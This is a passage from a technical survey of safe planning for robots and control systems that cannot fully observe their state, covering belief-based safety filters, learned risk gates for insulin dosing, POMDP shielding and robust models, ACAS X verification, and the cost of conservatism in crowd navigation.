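The layers can also work against each other. In one bumper run, the robot hit the right-hand wall, which left two separate groups of particles in its belief. The reference controller pulled it towards the goal, but the filter blocked that direction because many particles would have crossed the unsafe area, and the robot stood still. Vahs and colleagues handle this by switching the robot to the direction that reduces L fastest when L has not fallen for a second, which freed it in this case. They have no proof that this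 always works, and no guarantee for the three layers combined.

### A floating robot that finds its way by touch

Vahs and colleagues also ran the controller on a platform that floats on air bearings over a smooth floor, imitating weightlessness in two dimensions. The platform stands in for a free-flying robot whose cameras have failed inside a spacecraft and which has to reach a repair station. The robot knows the map but not its position, and can locate itself only by detecting impacts with the walls through its motion sensor. Its velocity estimate came from a motion-capture system with added noise. The belief had 8,000 particles, the information-gathering controller ran 10 times a second, and the safety filter ran 50 times a second. They used the Lyapunov function from simulation without changes.

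In one run, the station lay beyond a narrow corridor. The robot bumped the top wall after 12 seconds and could then estimate its vertical position well enough to go through the corridor at about 26 seconds. A second bump at 41 seconds fixed its horizontal position, so it could be sure of reaching the station. In another scenario, the robot started from two different places with the same belief, and needed one bump from one place and three from the other. These runs show that the method works in real time on real hardware, but there were too few to measure how often it fails.

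### Learned risk gates

All these filters need a model of the robot's motion and sensors to maintain the belief. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, do without a belief and learn to predict danger from recent history. Their main application is insulin dosing, where meals and the delayed effect of earlier doses are hidden. Every three minutes, the controller looks at the last 24 minutes of readings and doses, and does the following:

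1. For each possible dose a, a network predicts the risk ρ(a) of a safety violation in the near future.
2. Five other networks estimate the dose's long-term value. The controller combines the highest estimate, Q⁺, and the lowest, Q⁻, into (1 − ρ)Q⁺ + ρQ⁻.
3. It discards doses with a risk above 0.25 and picks the one with the highest combined value. If none are left, it picks the dose with the lowest risk.

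If the estimates for a dose range from 4 to 10, the combined value is 9.4 at a risk of 0.1 and 8.8 at a risk of 0.2. When all five networks agree, the combined value is the same at every level of risk, and only the threshold and a risk penalty during training make the controller cautious.

Liu and colleagues tested it on ten simulated patients in each age group over 14 days. The table gives the percentage of time that glucose was in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL and the percentage of time it was below that range, where low blood sugar becomes dangerous. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method. The POMDP planner maintains a belief.

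| Controller | Adults: in range, too low | Adolescents: in range, too low |
|---|---|---|
| Risk gate | 82.0, 4.2 | 71.6, 11.2 |
| PPO | 77.3, 2.2 | 65.7, 13.8 |
| POMDP planner | 74.4, 11.6 | 56.9, 10.0 |

The risk gate kept patients' blood sugar in range the longest and needed 4.4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 62 for the POMDP planner. But adults spent nearly twice as long with low blood sugar under the gate as under PPO, which has no safety mechanism. The gate's time in range also varied widely between patients, with standard deviations of 12 to 17 percentage points.

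In a navigation task, the risk gate cut the average safety cost from 110 with PPO to 37, while the reward fell from 11.4 to 5.4. In a second task, the cost fell from 278 to 106. Both reduced costs are still above 25, the usual limit in these benchmarks. Some other safe-learning methods had lower costs but much lower rewards.

Liu and colleagues' theory bounds the gap between an idealised version of their controller and the best safe one. It assumes that older history quickly stops mattering and that the risk predictor becomes accurate everywhere with enough data. The first assumption would fail for a robot that passed a stairwell before its history window began, whereas a belief could still include the stairwell.

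The check of the risk predictor is also limited because it compares two figures that both use the controller's own definition of risk. Predicted risk and the risk computed from the glucose level that followed fell on the same side of the threshold 98% of the time. The predicted risk was above the threshold on 48% of steps. If these predictions are for the doses the controller actually gave, it had no dose that met its own limit on nearly half of the steps.

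## When the model or the belief is wrong

A guarantee holds only if the robot's belief and model are right, and at the doorway they can be wrong in three ways. The robot's particles may include no drop, although the model allows one. The model may put the sensor's accuracy at 90% when it is 80%. Or the model may rule out something that can happen, such as the sensor reading "clear" in front of a drop. Using more particles helps only with the first problem.

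### States that the particles miss

If a state has probability p, then n independent particles all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a state of probability 0.001, 1,000 particles miss it 37% of the time and 10,000 miss it about 0.005% of the time. A state ten times rarer needs ten times as many particles for the same chance of a miss.

A shield that tests particles instead of the full belief support can allow an unsafe action. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they don't say how many particles are enough.

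Their root pruning also samples the effects of each action, by running the simulator once for each particle. Suppose a state has probability 0.001, and moving east from it hits an obstacle with probability 0.2. On average, one simulated move east in 5,000 hits the obstacle. With 1,000 particles, the check misses the danger 82% of the time, and with 10,000 it misses it 13.5% of the time.

A state that disappears from the belief may also never return. POMCP makes its new particles from the old ones, so if none of them includes a drop, even a hundred "drop" readings cannot restore that state unless the planner adds particles from elsewhere.

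For finite models, a shielded robot can avoid this problem by computing the exact support of its belief, as Zhou and colleagues' planner does. The planner then uses particles only to estimate rewards. This helps less with a chance constraint, because the planner still has to estimate how likely each state is.

### Bounds on the sampling error

POMCP's convergence proof assumes an endless search, so it doesn't limit the error after any particular number of simulated runs. Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, derive bounds that hold with certainty whenever the search stops. Their planner looks up the probability of each sampled trajectory in the model and counts the trajectory once, however often the search draws it. It then assumes the best or worst possible outcome for every trajectory it has not sampled. In the simplest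 case, the true value V of a policy satisfies

V̄ + (1 − P) V_min ≤ V ≤ V̄ + (1 − P) V_max

Here P is the total probability of the sampled trajectories, V̄ is what they contribute to the expected reward, and V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest total rewards a run can have. If the sampled trajectories cover 99% of the probability and contribute 40, and every run's total reward is between −100 and 50, the true expected reward is between 39 and 40.5.

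The same calculation can bound a policy's probability of failure. If the sampled trajectories cover 99% of the probability and none of them fails, the policy fails at most 1% of the time. The particles may still miss a drop, but its probability is then part of the uncovered 1%, which the bound counts as failure.

The planner compares actions using an interval of possible values for each one. An action whose upper bound is below another's lower bound cannot be the best, so the planner discards it permanently. If only one action is left, the search can stop.

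Barenboim and Indelman built two versions of POMCP with these bounds. One searches as usual and then takes the action with the highest lower bound, while the other also uses the bounds to guide the search. The table shows average total rewards for 15-step tasks.

| Problem | POMCP | Bounds for the final choice | Bounds for search and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | −5.59 | −1.05 | 1.53 |
| Rock Sample | 5.69 | 7.86 | 8.50 |
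| Caring for a baby | −12.49 | −12.13 | −11.97 |
| Navigating to a goal | 68.45 | 62.37 | 61.21 |

They attribute the weaker navigation result to the search being cautious when planning time is short, because it considers both best and worst cases. The bounds also become loose on large problems. With ten equally likely observations per step, there are 100,000 possible observation sequences over five steps, so 40,000 simulated runs can cover at most 40% of the probability. The method needs finite sets of states, actions and observations, and explicit probabilities instead of a black-box simulator.

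Many real sensors give continuous readings. In *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, Kong and Indelman (2026) group such readings into cells and prove bounds on the error in the planner's value estimate that hold with high probability. At best, the error shrinks like 1/√n with the number of simulated runs n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The constants in the bound depend on how much better the best action is than the next best, which a designer rarely knows. The bound measures error relative to the particle belief. If no remaining particle includes the drop, the estimate can be accurate for a doorway without a drop even though the real doorway has one.

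### Wrong probabilities and missing transitions

Suppose the model gives the doorway sensor an accuracy of 90%, but the sensor's real accuracy is 80%. The probability of a drop is 0.1, and the robot crosses only if all its readings are "clear".

| Readings | Risk according to the model | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |

Each extra reading makes the robot safer but doubles the factor by which the model understates the risk. A robot with a risk limit of 0.001 would stop after two readings and run a true risk four times that limit.

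A probability-one guarantee still holds under this kind of error because it depends only on which events are possible. For example, the one-way sensor never reads "clear" at a drop, and its modeled false-alarm rate is 10%. If the true rate is 40%, the robot still never falls, but at a safe doorway it needs 1.67 looks on average to get a "clear" reading, instead of 1.11.

Suppose instead that the sensor reads "clear" at a drop once in 1,000 times, an error that has probability zero in the model. After such a reading, the robot's support contains no drop, so the shield lets it cross. How often the robot falls depends on how many readings it takes. If it returns to base after its first "drop" reading, it falls about once in 10,000 trips. If it takes up to 1,000 readings before giving up, it falls on about 6% of trips, because at a drop it has a 63% chance of getting at least one false "clear".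 Under the model, both policies satisfy the specification with probability one.

A missing transition or observation also undermines a chance constraint, since Bayes' rule can never raise a probability that is zero. The robot can occasionally detect the error. If it receives an observation that the model rules out from every state in its belief, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the update fails, though this may happen only after the robot has fallen.

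*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) also addresses errors in the sensor model. It computes how far the observation probabilities may deviate from the model before a fixed finite-state controller stops being acceptable. If the robot crosses after one "clear" reading and the limit on failure is 2%, the sensor may report "clear" at a drop up to 20% of the time, a limit engineers can test a real sensor against.

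### Planning for a set of models

A robust POMDP contains a whole set of possible models, and the planner looks for the policy whose worst result over the set is best:

maximise over policies π the minimum over models M of V_M^π

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes an uncertainty set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. If tests show only that the doorway sensor is right between 80% and 95% of the time, a robust planner has to meet its safety limit even if the sensor is right only 80% of the time.

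The answer also depends on whether the true model stays fixed. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, let the probabilities change at every step, as if an opponent chose them. They prove that this problem is equivalent to a two-player game with limited information. If the opponent sees the full state, almost-sure safety, reachability and recurrence are still decidable in exponential time. Almost-sure persistence is undecidable, as it was for a single model. If the opponent's view is also limited, nobody knows whether almost-sure reachability is decidable.

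For an almost-sure reach-avoid specification, planning for a set of models is harder than planning for one only if the models differ in which transitions and observations are possible. If they all allow the same ones, with probabilities that stay above some positive minimum, one winning region works for all of them.

Letting the model change at every step can be too pessimistic, because an obstacle that might stand in any of three places could then jump between them. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko et al., 2025) instead assumes that one model from a finite list is true throughout the run. In its example, a robot crossing a windy grid senses only whether there is an obstacle in its row. If a controller is designed for one obstacle location, there is another location where it hits the obstacle at least once on average. The paper's algorithm,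 RFPG, repeatedly finds the model in which the current controller does worst and improves the controller for that model. With two memory states, the resulting controller has at most about a 2% chance of hitting the obstacle, wherever it is.

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapt this idea to larger problems. Their method, Lexpop, repeats three steps:

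1. Train a neural network with memory by reinforcement learning, on simulated runs from a small collection of models.
2. Extract a small finite-state controller that imitates the network.
3. Use a model checker to find the model on the full list in which the controller does worst, and add that model to the collection.

The table compares the worst-case values of the two algorithms after an hour, averaged over the middle half of ten runs. Higher is better.

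| Problem | States per model | Models | RFPG | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299 | 295 |
| Fixed obstacles | 380 | 12,000 | −205 | −218 |
| Avoidance, large version | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228 | −171 |
| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,114 | −87 |

RFPG is better on the small problems and far worse on the large ones, where its calculations cover every state. Hudák and colleagues had to restrict it to one memory state on the drone and moving-obstacle problems, so those two comparisons partly reflect its lack of memory. Picking training models at random instead of by their worst-case results made learning on the drone problem unstable and produced much worse controllers.

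Errors in training can't invalidate the worst-case value that the model checker calculates over the list of models. If one of those models matches the real environment, the controller will do at least that well on average. But the calculation doesn't account for a transition that every model omits.

### Learning with part of a model or none

Since a shield against unsafe states needs only the possible transitions and observations, the robot can learn everything else from experience. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) combine such a shield with deep reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. The shield keeps the robot safe while it explores, and they find that it can also speed up learning and improve the final policy. In their tests, agents trained with a shield stayed safe after it was removed, so a designer could switch off a shield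 that was too cautious. Without the shield, though, the evidence that the robot is safe comes from those tests rather than from a proof.

If the designer doesn't know what is possible, the robot can also try to learn that. Tappler et al. (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, learn a model of the environment from observed behaviour and build shields from it. They also describe earlier work that updates the transition probabilities at regular intervals and then computes new shields. A learned model can lack transitions for the same reason that a set of particles can lack states. If an action has a dangerous outcome one time in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the outcome won't occur in 1,000 trials.

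*Model-free Motion Planning of Autonomous Agents for Complex Tasks* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2023) trains a robot on tasks in linear temporal logic without building a model. The robot is rewarded for reaching accepting states in the product POMDP. A recurrent neural network estimates the value of each action from recent observations and the automaton's recent states. If the robot can't tell what those states are, the network uses recent labels instead. Labels can be random, so a formula can refer to events that happen only some of the time.

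In a preliminary test with a single goal, a robot learned to cross a ten-by-ten grid in 1,000 episodes of 500 steps. A network with memory learned faster and earned more reward than two networks without memory. Hitting an obstacle only left the robot where it was. A model-free learner finds out which actions are unsafe by taking them, so a real robot would need to train for those 500,000 steps in a simulator, which is also a model and may be wrong.

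*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* shows what a learner without a model can prove about a limit on expected cost. The agent keeps only its last l actions and the observations around them, and treats this window as though it were the full state. If costs are between 0 and 1 per step, forgetting everything older changes a policy's expected discounted cost by at most

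δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

where κ measures how quickly old information loses its influence. To be safe, the designer lowers the cost limit by δ(l). Any policy that meets the lower limit in the simplified problem then meets the original limit in the real one.

With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, getting the error below 0.1 takes a window of 11 actions. The paper's test grid has five observations and four actions, which gives about 10¹⁵ such windows, and the algorithm stores values for each one. The guarantee also covers only the average cost of all the policies tried during learning, so early policies, and even the last one, may break the limit.

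The bound requires any two beliefs to move closer together after the same action and observation. The doorway example does not meet this requirement. Before any reading, the probability of a drop is 0.1, and after one "clear" reading it is 0.012. A "drop" reading would raise these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.1, so the gap between them would grow from 0.088 to 0.4. The drop never moves, so old readings stay relevant for as long as the robot stands there.

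### ACAS X

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The older version, TCAS, follows hand-written rules that became too complex to adapt easily. According to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020), TCAS's successor, ACAS X, replaces most of these rules with large tables of costs that engineers compute in advance by dynamic programming.

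The tables treat the positions and speeds of both aircraft as known. In flight, the system has only noisy measurements, so it keeps a set of possible states, each with a weight. It looks up the cost of each advisory in each state and chooses the advisory with the lowest weighted average cost. Suppose one state has weight 0.7 and another has weight 0.3. If climbing has a cost of 10 in the first state and 50 in the second, its average cost is 22. If descending has costs of 40 and 5, its average is 29.5, so the system advises a climb.

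This shortcut, known as QMDP, avoids solving the full POMDP. It plans as if all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, so it assigns no value to gathering information. That would be a serious flaw in a robot at the doorway, which has to decide whether to look again. It matters less for an aircraft, whose surveillance delivers new measurements whatever the pilot does. But the tables minimise expected cost, and this does not guarantee a limit on the probability of a collision, so the evidence for the system's safety has to come from checks on the finished logic.

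In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used formal verification to check ACAS X. They established, with computer-checked proofs, the conditions under which each advisory keeps two aircraft apart, given their assumptions about how the aircraft move. In some cases, the advice from a version of ACAS X then in development conflicted with these conditions.

Another check was stress testing, in which a program searches a simulator for failures. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the set-up for encounters between two or three aircraft. A failure is a near mid-air collision, where two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The program controls the random seeds for the simulated sensors, aircraft and pilots. It scores each run by adding up the logarithms of the step probabilities, and gives runs without a failure an infinite penalty. The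 highest-scoring run is therefore the most likely failure.

The searches found simulated encounters in which ACAS X failed to prevent a near mid-air collision. Regulators could still prefer it to TCAS because they were comparing how often each system fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X had a lower probability of near mid-air collisions and better alert rates than TCAS in simulated encounters. In September 2018, the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS.

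A stress test can find only failures that the simulator can produce. If real pilots respond in a way that the pilot model leaves out, no choice of random seeds will reveal the problem. Flight tests can reveal it, but *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that scripted tests cover only a few encounters, in which the aircraft can stay safely apart. Before deployment, the version of the system for large aircraft also flew across the United States for nine months. Flights on that scale can expose unexpected behaviour, but near mid-air collisions are too rare for them to measure how often the system would fail to prevent one.

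## The price of safety in task performance

Every guarantee rules out some actions, so the robot usually takes longer or earns less reward. Part of this loss comes from the requirement itself. If a detour is the only route with no risk of a fall, a designer who demands zero risk has to accept the detour, however good the planner is. The rest comes from conservatism, which means the method rejects actions or routes that would in fact have met the specification. A better planner or model can reduce conservatism.

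Let V* be the highest expected reward without any safety requirement, V_s the highest that any policy can earn while meeting the requirement, and V what the robot actually earns. Then

V* − V = (V* − V_s) + (V_s − V)

where V* − V_s is the unavoidable price of the requirement and V_s − V is the loss caused by the method. When Ho and colleagues call worst-case limits "overly conservative" for robots that cannot see their state, they are objecting to the unavoidable price, which no better algorithm would lower. The loss caused by the method explains why, on one refuelling grid in Sheng and colleagues' shielding tests, two ways of enforcing the same winning region earned very different returns.

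In large problems nobody knows V_s, so experiments usually report only the total. The doorway is small enough to show both parts.

### The doorway as a trade-off curve

Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 1 for each look at the doorway, 0 for going through, and 10 for a detour that avoids the doorway. As before, the probability of a drop is 0.1 and the sensor is right 90% of the time. If the robot looks, it takes the detour as soon as it gets a "drop" reading.

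| Rule | Average cost | Risk of falling | Extra cost per fall avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross without looking | 0 | 0.1 | – |
| Look once | 2.8 | 0.01 | 31 |
| Look up to twice | 4.52 | 0.001 | 191 |
| Always take the detour | 10 | 0 | 5,480 |

Under the two-look rule, the robot always looks once, looks again 82% of the time and takes the detour 27% of the time, so its expected cost is 1 + 0.82 + 2.7 = 4.52. The last column divides each increase in cost by the corresponding reduction in risk.

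The last step, from one fall in 1,000 trips to none, adds 5.48 to the average cost of a trip, or 5,480 for every fall prevented. If a fall does as much damage as the cost of 1,000 looks, the second look is justified but the detour isn't. The designer may still want the detour if people use the stairwell. Looking more often doesn't avoid this choice, because with up to seven looks the average cost is 10.50, more than that of the detour, and the risk is still above zero.

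Some of these costs come from unnecessary caution. Suppose the risk limit is 0.0002. Two looks are too risky, so a robot following this kind of rule needs up to three, at an average cost of 5.99. It gives up after a single "drop" reading, even though one reading in ten at a safe doorway is wrong. A robot that keeps looking until "clear" readings lead by three or "drop" readings lead by two has a risk of 0.00014 and an average cost of 4.66, so at least 1.32 of the simpler rule's cost is avoidable. Even with better rules, the average cost rises as the limit tightens, by roughly 1 for each ninefold cut in risk.

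### Guaranteeing a minimum payoff

A designer can also state the guarantee as a minimum payoff. Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)*, look for the policy with the highest expected payoff among those that earn at least a threshold t on every possible run. This guarantee rules out crashes if the model gives them a very low payoff.

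In one example, a robot has to mine ore that is type 1 with probability 0.9 and type 2 otherwise. Success is worth 100, halved for each step the robot takes. A mining mode designed for one type always works on that type and fails catastrophically on the other. A safe mode works 60% of the time on either type and does no harm when it fails. The robot can also use a step to identify the type exactly with a sensor.

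| Guaranteed payoff required | Best policy | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Use the type-1 mode at once | 45 | 0 |
| 5 | Try the safe mode up to twice, then sense | 37 | 6.25 |
| 12 | Try the safe mode once, then sense | 35 | 12.5 |
| 25 | Sense first | 25 | 25 |

Any guarantee above zero lowers average performance by at least 7.5. It rules out the gamble on type 1, and no policy without that gamble averages more than 37.5.

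The robot enforces a guarantee of 5 by tracking how much it still needs. Because payoffs halve at each step, the requirement doubles after every failed attempt, from 5 to 10 to 20. Sensing immediately guarantees 25, but trying the safe mode first guarantees only 12.5 if the attempt fails. The robot may use the safe mode while it needs 5 or 10, but must sense when it needs 20. Its belief about the ore is the same each time, so a policy based on the belief alone could not switch from allowing the safe mode to requiring sensing.

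Before the run, the planner computes the best payoff it can guarantee from each belief support, assuming the worst outcome of every random event. It then runs POMCP using only actions that keep the guarantee achievable. Because the planner checks actions against the belief support, the guarantee holds even if POMCP's particles represent the belief poorly. The computed payoff is exact only if the robot can observe its rewards, but a lower bound can be used otherwise.

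On a version of RockSample with 10,207 states, the average payoff was about 15.7 when the guaranteed minimum payoff was 6 or less, and fell to 11.3 when the guaranteed minimum was above 6.5. In a hallway with traps, the average payoff fell from about 7,137 with no guarantee to 6,161 with a guaranteed minimum of 5,150. Preparing the RockSample guarantees took about three minutes, and each decision took 0.8 seconds.

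A guarantee that holds on every run can reduce task performance because it covers even the least likely outcomes. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* relaxes this guarantee by requiring a payoff of at least τ with probability at least 1 − α. Its planner, RAMCP, initially treats every run as falling short of τ. Whenever a simulated run reaches τ, the planner adds that history to a separate tree, computes its exact probability and lowers its upper bound on the risk. RAO\*, by contrast, treats unexplored branches as safe. In the paper's example with a risk limit of 2/3, a RAO\* search that stops early estimates a risk of 1/4 for a policy whose true risk is at least 3/4. RAMCP can only overestimate the risk, so stopping its search early can reduce the payoff but does not compromise safety.

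The average payoff tended to fall as the permitted risk fell. Ruling out random choices lowered it by more than one might expect. In a hallway problem with 67,584 states and a permitted risk of 41%, the planner averaged 1,167 when it could randomise and 645 when it could not. The doorway example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. With a limit of 0.05, a robot that must always follow the same rule from the first table has an average cost of 2.8. The average cost falls to 1.56 if the robot can cross without looking on four trips in nine and look once on the others.

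### When more information helps

A sensor reading is useful only if it can change what the robot does. Under a strict risk limit it often can, because without it the robot must usually take the slow route. With a limit of 0.01, a robot with no sensor could cross the doorway on one trip in ten and would have to take the detour on the rest, at an average cost of 9. One sensor reading lowers the average cost to 2.8 at the same risk.

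Vahs and colleagues argue that the reach-avoid problem itself requires gathering information, because a very uncertain robot cannot confirm that it has reached its goal or that it will stay safe. With only the safety filter, their Antenna robot almost never reached its goal.

Gathering information can also both lower the risk and raise the average payoff, if the delay doesn't reduce the payoff too much. For the mining robot, sensing first removes the 10% chance of catastrophic failure that comes with guessing type 1. If each step multiplies the payoff by γ, guessing yields 90γ on average and sensing yields 100γ², so sensing also has the higher average payoff when γ is above 0.9. At γ = 0.95, sensing yields 90.25 and guessing yields 85.5, but at the example's γ = 0.5, sensing yields only 25 and guessing yields 45.

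The quality of the sensor can matter more than the number of readings. The one-way sensor never reads "clear" at a drop, and it gives a false alarm on 10% of looks when there is no drop. If the doorway robot uses this sensor, looks up to twice and crosses after any "clear" reading, its average cost is 2.28 and its risk is zero. With the ordinary sensor, the cost of zero risk was 10.

Even with this sensor, looking again eventually just delays the robot. After one "drop" reading, a second look lowers the expected remaining cost from 10 to 6.74. After two such readings, the robot is 92% sure there is a drop, and a third look would raise the expected remaining cost to 10.26.

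### The freezing robot problem

A conservative planner can stop a robot altogether in a crowd. Trautman (2013) describes this freezing robot problem in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. Once the crowd is dense enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, although a usable path typically exists.

One reason safety can reduce task performance is that predictions become less certain further into the future. If the radius of the region around each person grows by half a metre per second, it reaches 2 metres after four seconds, and the regions around two people walking 4 metres apart leave no gap. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion". The paper adds that a crowd may also hide the landmarks a robot uses to work out its position, so the robot may have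 to choose where to move and point its camera to find them.

Fitting the shape of the regions to the prediction errors removes some of the conservatism. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, replace circles with ellipses. Their method learns the usual direction of the errors from past predictions for each person, then uses adaptive conformal prediction to set the size of the ellipse. If errors reach 0.9 metres along a person's path but only 0.3 metres across it, an ellipse with those semi-axes has a third of the area of a circle with a 0.9-metre radius.

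In simulations with 20 people in a 12-metre square, the ellipses had 60% less area than adaptive circles and contained the person's true position more often, by 3 to 6 percentage points. When pedestrians moved differently from those in training, the robot reached its goal 6 to 7 percentage points more often than with earlier methods and collided 5 to 7 points less often. Part of this improvement comes from a change in training that penalises the worst runs. The regions only add to a penalty term during training, so they do not guarantee that the robot will stay outside them.

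A safety proof can make regions larger than necessary. Guo and colleagues add a margin around every person based on the square root of the sum of all the squared prediction errors at a given moment. If the planner tracks nine people and each prediction is off by 0.3 metres, this combined error is 0.9 metres. The planner also requires a safe distance over its whole planning horizon, although the proof needs it only for the next step.

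Trautman argues that smaller regions can't solve the problem in general. Suppose the planner is given the exact path everyone will walk and treats those paths as fixed. Each extra person takes away some free space, so in a dense enough crowd no good path remains. People walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor even when the crowd is sparse. The planner doesn't account for people making way. Even a perfect prediction of where they would walk if the robot were absent can be wrong about what they do when it approaches.

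### Modelling how people make way

Trautman's planner predicts the robot's path and the pedestrians' paths together. It starts with a separate prediction for each of them, then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

for every pair and every time step. Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room people usually leave, and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two paths meet and 0.99 if they stay 3h apart. Combinations in which everyone moves aside a little become the most likely, and the robot follows its own part of the best one. If someone doesn't make way, new observations outweigh the assumption and the robot goes around. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people will always yield, because it would produce an aggressive robot.

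He tested the planner in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during lunch, in a study with 488 runs. The robot had to cross 6 metres at up to 0.3 metres per second. A run counted as unsafe if he had to stop the robot because a collision seemed imminent.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Without a model of cooperation | 126 | 63% |
| With cooperation, one goal per person | 89 | 28% |
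| With cooperation, several possible goals | 108 | 19% |

The planner without cooperation often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, which made it more dangerous because the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do that safely. A more cautious planner, which drove straight ahead and only adjusted its speed, made no progress in crowds denser than about 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, nearly every run with the planners in the table was unsafe.

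Part of the gap between 63% and 19% arises because the cooperative planner had more of its runs in sparse crowds. Based on its failure rates at each density, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe if it had faced the same mix of densities as the planner without cooperation. That would make it about twice as safe, rather than three times as safe, as Trautman reports. Trautman also decided when to stop the robot, so his expectations could have influenced the results.

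Other remedies act before the robot freezes or model its interaction with people differently. *Frozone* (2020) identifies pedestrians who are likely to block the robot and steers it away from the area where it would freeze. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) treats the crowd as a game and computes an equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. A planner that relies on cooperation is less certain to be safe, because its safety depends partly on people reacting as the model predicts. Planners that instead keep people outside error regions take longer, as Sheng and colleagues' robot did in dense crowds.

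### When no action is permitted

A robot with a strict safety limit may have no action that meets it. The robot can then stop, relax the limit or hand control to a person.

Stopping suits a slow robot on open ground, but it has its own risks. A robot moving at 2 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared travels another metre before it stops. A car that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going, and a hovering drone drains its battery. *Frozone* warns that halting in front of pedestrians can cause a collision. Guo and colleagues therefore count braking as safe only if it passes the same test as any other manoeuvre.

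People also have to understand what a stopped robot is doing. In the dining hall, people couldn't tell whether a motionless robot was switched off or waiting for them. When a collision was imminent, Trautman's cooperative planner stopped the robot's forward motion but let it keep turning as it looked for a way through, which made its intentions easier to read.

Relaxing the risk limit keeps the robot moving, but someone needs to know that the original guarantee no longer holds. ConstrainedZero raises its threshold automatically so that at least one action always passes. When RAMCP can't meet its limit, it chooses the action with the lowest upper bound on risk and can report this. If the permitted risk is 5% and the bound after the first search is 12%, the chance of failing to meet the specification is at most 12%. The operator can see that figure before the robot moves and cancel the run.

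Handing over control works if a capable person is ready to take it. Human drivers steered Trautman's robot by remote control in 85 runs without needing an emergency stop, although they found crowds above 0.8 people per square metre extremely difficult. But a robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 10 metres if the person takes five seconds to respond. A hospital robot can usually wait in a corridor until someone responds, but a car in the middle lane of a motorway has to keep driving, so its planner needs to have a low-risk manoeuvre ready, such as moving to the hard shoulder.
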